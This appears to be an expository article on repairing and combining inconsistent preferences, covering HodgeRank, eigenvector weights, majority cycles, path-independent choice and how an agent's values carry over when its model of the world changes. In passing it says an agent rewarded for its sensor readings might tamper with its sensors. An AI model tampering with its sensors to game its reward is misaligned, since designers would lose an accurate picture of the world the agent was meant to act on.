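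If everyone has compared every pair of options, and everyone's comparisons count equally, least-squares repair gives the same scores whether we average people's strengths before the repair or their scores after it. This is because an option's score is then the sum of its strengths divided by the number of options.

In this example, a negative strength means that the person prefers the second outing.

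| | Beach over museum | Museum over hike | Hike over beach | Scores (beach, museum, hike) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1, −1/3, −2/3 |
| Bilal | −2 | 1 | 3 | −5/3, 1, 2/3 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1/3, 1/3, 0 |

The scores in the last row are the averages of the two friends' scores. Applying least squares to the average strengths gives the same scores.

Real records usually have gaps. As Csató (2026), in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*, points out, collecting every comparison can take too long, and may be impossible when the data come from elsewhere. The scores then follow a more general formula, which *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) gives as

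s = L†Dᵀy.

Here y lists the strengths, D records which two options each comparison involved, and L† is a generalised inverse of L = DᵀD, which depends only on which pairs people compared. The scores are still linear in the strengths, but repairing first uses a separate L for each person, while combining first uses one L for everybody. The order can therefore matter, but only if people skipped different pairs.

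Suppose Ana prefers the beach to the museum by 2 and the museum to the hike by 2, but hasn't compared the beach with the hike. Bilal has compared only the beach and the hike, and prefers the hike by 3.

| | Beach | Museum | Hike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's scores | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Bilal's scores | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Repair first, then average | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Combine first, then repair | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

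The two orders give opposite rankings. If we repair first, Ana's scores put the beach 4 above the hike, and averaging her scores with Bilal's gives this inferred preference the same weight as his direct comparison. If we combine first, his is the only direct comparison between those outings, and it gets twice the weight of the indirect comparison through the museum.

Combining first gives each comparison equal weight, so people who answer more questions have more influence. Repairing first gives each person equal weight, but also counts opinions they never expressed, such as Bilal's score of 0 for the museum.

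Repairing first changes the result only because of the gaps in what people compared. Suppose we replace each stated strength with the difference between that person's repaired scores for the two options, but only for pairs the person compared. Pooling these differences gives the same scores as combining first, because least squares leaves the sum of each option's strengths unchanged. We can therefore repair first without changing the result, as long as we keep a record of which pairs each person compared.

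### When other repair methods disagree

With some repair methods, the order of the steps matters even when nobody has skipped a comparison. In one widely used family of decision methods, people state ratios, such as "this option is twice as good as that one". Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences, so least squares works as before and gives each option a weight proportional to the geometric mean of its ratios. Decision analysts commonly combine people's judgments either before or after repairing them, and *My part is bigger than yours* (2024) notes that the two orders are equivalent under this method.

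The most popular method, though, is the eigenvector method. It chooses weights w so that

Σⱼ aᵢⱼwⱼ = λwᵢ

for every option i, where aᵢⱼ is how many times better the person said i was than j, and λ is the same for all options. Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, give an example in which two people compare five options. The method gives the first option the highest weight for each person, at 23.06 per cent against 22.43 per cent for the second. But if we combine their ratios first, the second option wins by 23.12 per cent to 22.69.

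The margins are small, and both people said the first two options were equally good. The geometric mean method gives a tie in both orders. Bozóki and Csató note that nobody has yet examined how often the eigenvector method has this problem.

### Majority voting after individual repair

Repairing each individual's preferences first doesn't stop a majority vote from cycling. Ana, Bilal and Chloe's original rankings needed no repair, but their majority preferences were still cyclic.

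Individual repair can even remove a cycle from every member's preferences and then reproduce it in the majority's. Suppose all three friends prefer the beach to the museum, the museum to the hike, and the hike to the beach. Minimal-edit repair finds three equally good rankings for each friend, and the procedure picks one at random for each. If at least two friends get the same ranking, the majority follows it. If all three get different rankings, which has a probability of 6/27, or about 22 per cent, each friend's preferences are coherent but the majority's have the original cycle.

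Majority voting therefore needs a repair at the end whether or not the friends' individual preferences are repaired first. Repairing them first only adds chance, because even when the majority preference is coherent, the random picks decide which outing ranks first. A sum of utilities, however, does need the individual repairs first.

### Restoring path independence

Some procedures return a set of acceptable options instead of a ranking. A choice function C specifies which options a person would accept from any menu. It is path-independent if

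C(X ∪ Y) = C(C(X) ∪ Y)

for all menus X and Y, which means that narrowing down part of the menu first doesn't change the final choice.

*Combining two choice functions and enforcing natural properties* (Wilson, 2020) shows that combining two people's choice functions can destroy path independence. Keeping every option that either person accepts preserves it but narrows the choice very little. If we keep only the options that both accept, or let one person choose from what the other has accepted, the result may depend on the path. *Lexicographic Composition of Choice Functions* (2022) finds that when choice functions are applied in sequence, the way earlier choices limit later ones affects whether the combined function is path independent.

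Wilson restores the property by rejecting more options. If the pair would accept nothing from a menu, Wilson puts options back. The order of these steps matters too. Suppose Ana likes the beach best and hasn't decided between the museum and the hike. Bilal isn't sure whether his favourite is the museum or the hike, but the beach comes second either way. From all three outings, Ana accepts only the beach and Bilal accepts only the other two, so there is no outing they both accept. But if the choice is between the beach and one other outing, the beach is the only one they both accept.

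If the procedure enforces path independence first, the empty choice from the full menu makes the choice from every smaller menu empty too. Filling the gaps with whatever either friend would accept then makes all three outings acceptable. If the procedure fills the gap first and then enforces path independence, only the beach remains. This answer is more useful, but the combined choices match Ana's on every menu, so Bilal might reasonably object.

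Wilson (2023), in *Enforcing natural properties of choice functions, with application for combination*, adds that one person's recorded choices may also lack path independence, because the questioning was incomplete or the answers were inconsistent. The same repair could therefore be applied before combining people's choices, afterwards, or both.

It isn't clear that groups should be path-independent. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) argues that a choice between three candidates should be fair to all three and their supporters, while splitting the decision into rounds ignores whoever isn't in the current round. In the friends' original cycle, for example, a fair rule might keep all three outings, which a path-independent rule that followed the majority in each pair couldn't do.

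### When the options themselves change

So far the options have stayed the same, but an agent can discover that its preferences were about things that don't exist, or that it divided the world up badly. A model's ontology is the set of things and states it contains. When a new model of the world leaves an agent's goal undefined, the agent faces what de Blanc (2011) called an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

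His example is an agent with a goal about temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms at all. People have such crises too. niplav describes someone who values the continuation of their life and reads Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, whose thought experiments about teleporting and dividing people make "continuation" hard to define. This person would probably try to carry the value over to their new view instead of giving it up.

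An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about what its sensors report, since the possible reports stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this because designers care about the world, and an agent rewarded for its sensor readings might tamper with the sensors.

His solution is a pair of maps between the two models. Each model has finitely many states, which the agent can't see directly. An action changes the state with certain probabilities, and the state produces an observation. The map φ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and ψ takes each old state to a distribution over new ones. A new state's utility is the average utility of the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ assigns them for that new state.

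A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, we can translate the state into the old model with φ, apply the action there, and translate the result back with ψ. This should give nearly the same probabilities as applying the action in the new model. If T₀ and T₁ are an action's transition probabilities in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ are the observation probabilities, the maps should make

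ψT₀φ ≈ T₁, φT₁ψ ≈ T₀, A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀.

De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the maps with the smallest total divergence. His printed formula for the observations includes an extra matrix that doesn't fit the dimensions, but his text states the conditions given above.

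He tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at either end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, and the second and fourth positions with the old second and third. It divided the middle position about equally between those two. The right-hand end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the new fourth position would have had a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

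The method doesn't require anyone to specify which old state corresponds to which new one. But it relies entirely on how states behave, so if two states behave identically, it can't determine which one the agent valued. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it was too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

niplav restated the method for a standard model of decision-making in which each state has a reward, and pointed out another limitation. If the agent visits the same states by the same actions in a different order, the rewards have the same total, so the model can't represent a wish to reach a good state sooner.

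### Carrying a preference graph over to new options

niplav's alternative starts from a graph with consistent preference strengths. For each old option, someone has to say what it turned out to be. The share c(a, x) is the extent to which old option a turned out to be new option x. An option's shares add up to 1 if it carries over completely, to less if it was a partly confused idea, and to 0 if there was no such thing. The strength with which the agent prefers new option x to new option y is then

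w*(x, y) = Σ c(a, x) c(b, y) w(a, b),

where the sum covers every pair of old options in which the agent preferred a to b by w(a, b). The new strengths may be inconsistent, so the last step is a repair, for example by HodgeRank.

In niplav's example, someone prefers land animals to air animals and air animals to water animals, then learns a better way to classify them.

| | Mammals | Insects | Birds | Fish |
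| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land animals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Air animals | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Water animals | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The post gives strengths of 1 for land over air, 2 for air over water and 1 for land over water. These can't be right, because the method requires the first two strengths to add up to the third. Suppose instead that the strengths are 1, 1 and 2.

The preference for land over air favours mammals over insects by 0.5 × 0.45 × 1 = 0.225. But some mammals live in the air or water, so other comparisons favour insects:

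- land over air: 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05
- air over water: 0.45 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.045
- land over water: 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1.

These add up to 0.195, so the net preference is for mammals, by 0.03. The other comparisons work in the same way.

| Preference | Net strength |
| --- | --- |
| Mammals over insects | 0.03 |
| Mammals over birds | 0.18 |
| Mammals over fish | 0.99 |
| Insects over birds | 0.225 |
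| Insects over fish | 1.305 |
| Birds over fish | 0.405 |

Least squares gives insects 0.375, mammals 0.30, birds 0 and fish −0.675. Insects come first, although the direct comparison slightly favours mammals.

There was no cycle to repair, and there never can be at this stage. Let u be the agent's old utility function. For each new option x, let K(x) be the sum of its shares and v(x) the average old utility of what went into it, weighted by those shares. The net strength of x over y is then

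K(x)K(y)[v(x) − v(y)],

so the net preferences always follow the order of v. If we give land, air and water animals utilities of 1, 0 and −1, the averages are about 0.57 for mammals, 0.53 for insects, 0 for birds and −1 for fish. Insects overtake mammals because their shares add up to 0.95 against 0.7, which makes all their strengths larger.

If the old preferences had a utility function, using these averages directly therefore seems better. The averages assume that the old categories are equally important or equally large, which is doubtful for real animals, but the graph method also treats the categories equally. Neither approach can assign a value to anything in the new model that corresponds to nothing in the old one.

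The graph method has two advantages over de Blanc's. Its options can be whole histories, so it can represent a wish to reach a good state sooner, and the number of steps grows only with the number of old preferences times the square of the number of new options. But someone has to supply the shares, whereas de Blanc's method computes the correspondence.

### Repairing after every change

If the model changes more than once, an agent can repair its preferences after each change or wait until the end. niplav shows that the two orders can give different results with HodgeRank.

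Suppose an agent prefers a to b by 1. In the first change, a becomes d with a share of 0.28, while b splits into c and e, with shares of 0.57 and 0.43. The agent now prefers d to c by 0.1596 and d to e by 0.1204, and has no preference between c and e. In the second change, d turns out not to exist. A share of 0.014 of c becomes f, and e splits into f and g, with shares of 0.34 and 0.66.

If the agent waits to repair, both of its preferences disappear along with d, and HodgeRank scores f and g equally. If it repairs after the first change, the scores put e above c by 0.0392. This preference remains after the second change and puts g above f by 0.66 × 0.014 × 0.0392, or about 0.0004. This tiny difference decides the choice when nothing else separates the two.

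The agent never had a reason to prefer e to c, because both were part of b. The preference appears only because c was larger and so got a larger share of the preference against b.

niplav conjectures that some repair method gives the same result whether the agent repairs after every change or only at the end. As stated, this is true for an uninteresting reason, since a method that always declares all options equally good would qualify. We would also want the method to leave consistent strengths alone, as HodgeRank does, and then no method can work.

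To see why, suppose again that the agent prefers a to b by 1. This time a becomes d completely, and b splits into c and e, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The agent prefers d to c by 0.6 and d to e by 0.4. Consider what happens if one of the new options then disappears and the other two stay as they are:

- If e disappears, an agent that waits has only the preference for d over c by 0.6, which is consistent, so the repair leaves it alone. An agent that repaired earlier must get the same result, so its earlier repair must also have put d above c by 0.6.
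- If c disappears, the same argument shows that the earlier repair must have put d above e by 0.4, and therefore e above c by 0.2.
- If d disappears, the agent that repaired earlier still prefers e to c by 0.2. An agent that waits has no preference between c and e, so its method must turn that blank into a preference for e by 0.2.

But if b had split in the opposite proportions, the method would have to turn the same blank into a 0.2 preference for c, and it can't produce both results from the same blank.

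An agent can avoid this result by storing more than preference strengths. If its original preferences had a utility function, it can keep two totals for each option: the sum of the option's shares, and the sum of each share multiplied by the corresponding old utility. After each change, it calculates new totals from the previous ones. It divides the second total by the first only when it needs a utility, so the timing of the divisions makes no difference. In both examples, c and e keep the utility of b, so no preference arises between them.

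Order dependence matters most for an algorithm that keeps running and learning. Two copies with the same data and the same sequence of discoveries could end up with different preferences because one ran its repairs every night and the other once a year. Anyone who controlled the schedule could influence the result without changing any recorded preference. The order of arguments can change a person's conclusions in a similar way, but the algorithm could have avoided the problem by keeping better records.

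An algorithm has to act between changes to its model, so it can't put off repair indefinitely. But it can act on a repaired copy and keep the original record unchanged. When its model changes, it goes back to people's original comparisons, applies all the translations so far, and repairs the result again. This takes more storage and computation, but it lets the algorithm undo a translation that turns out to be wrong. Keeping the original comparisons doesn't help if people have since changed their minds, so the algorithm would still need to ask them about the new options.
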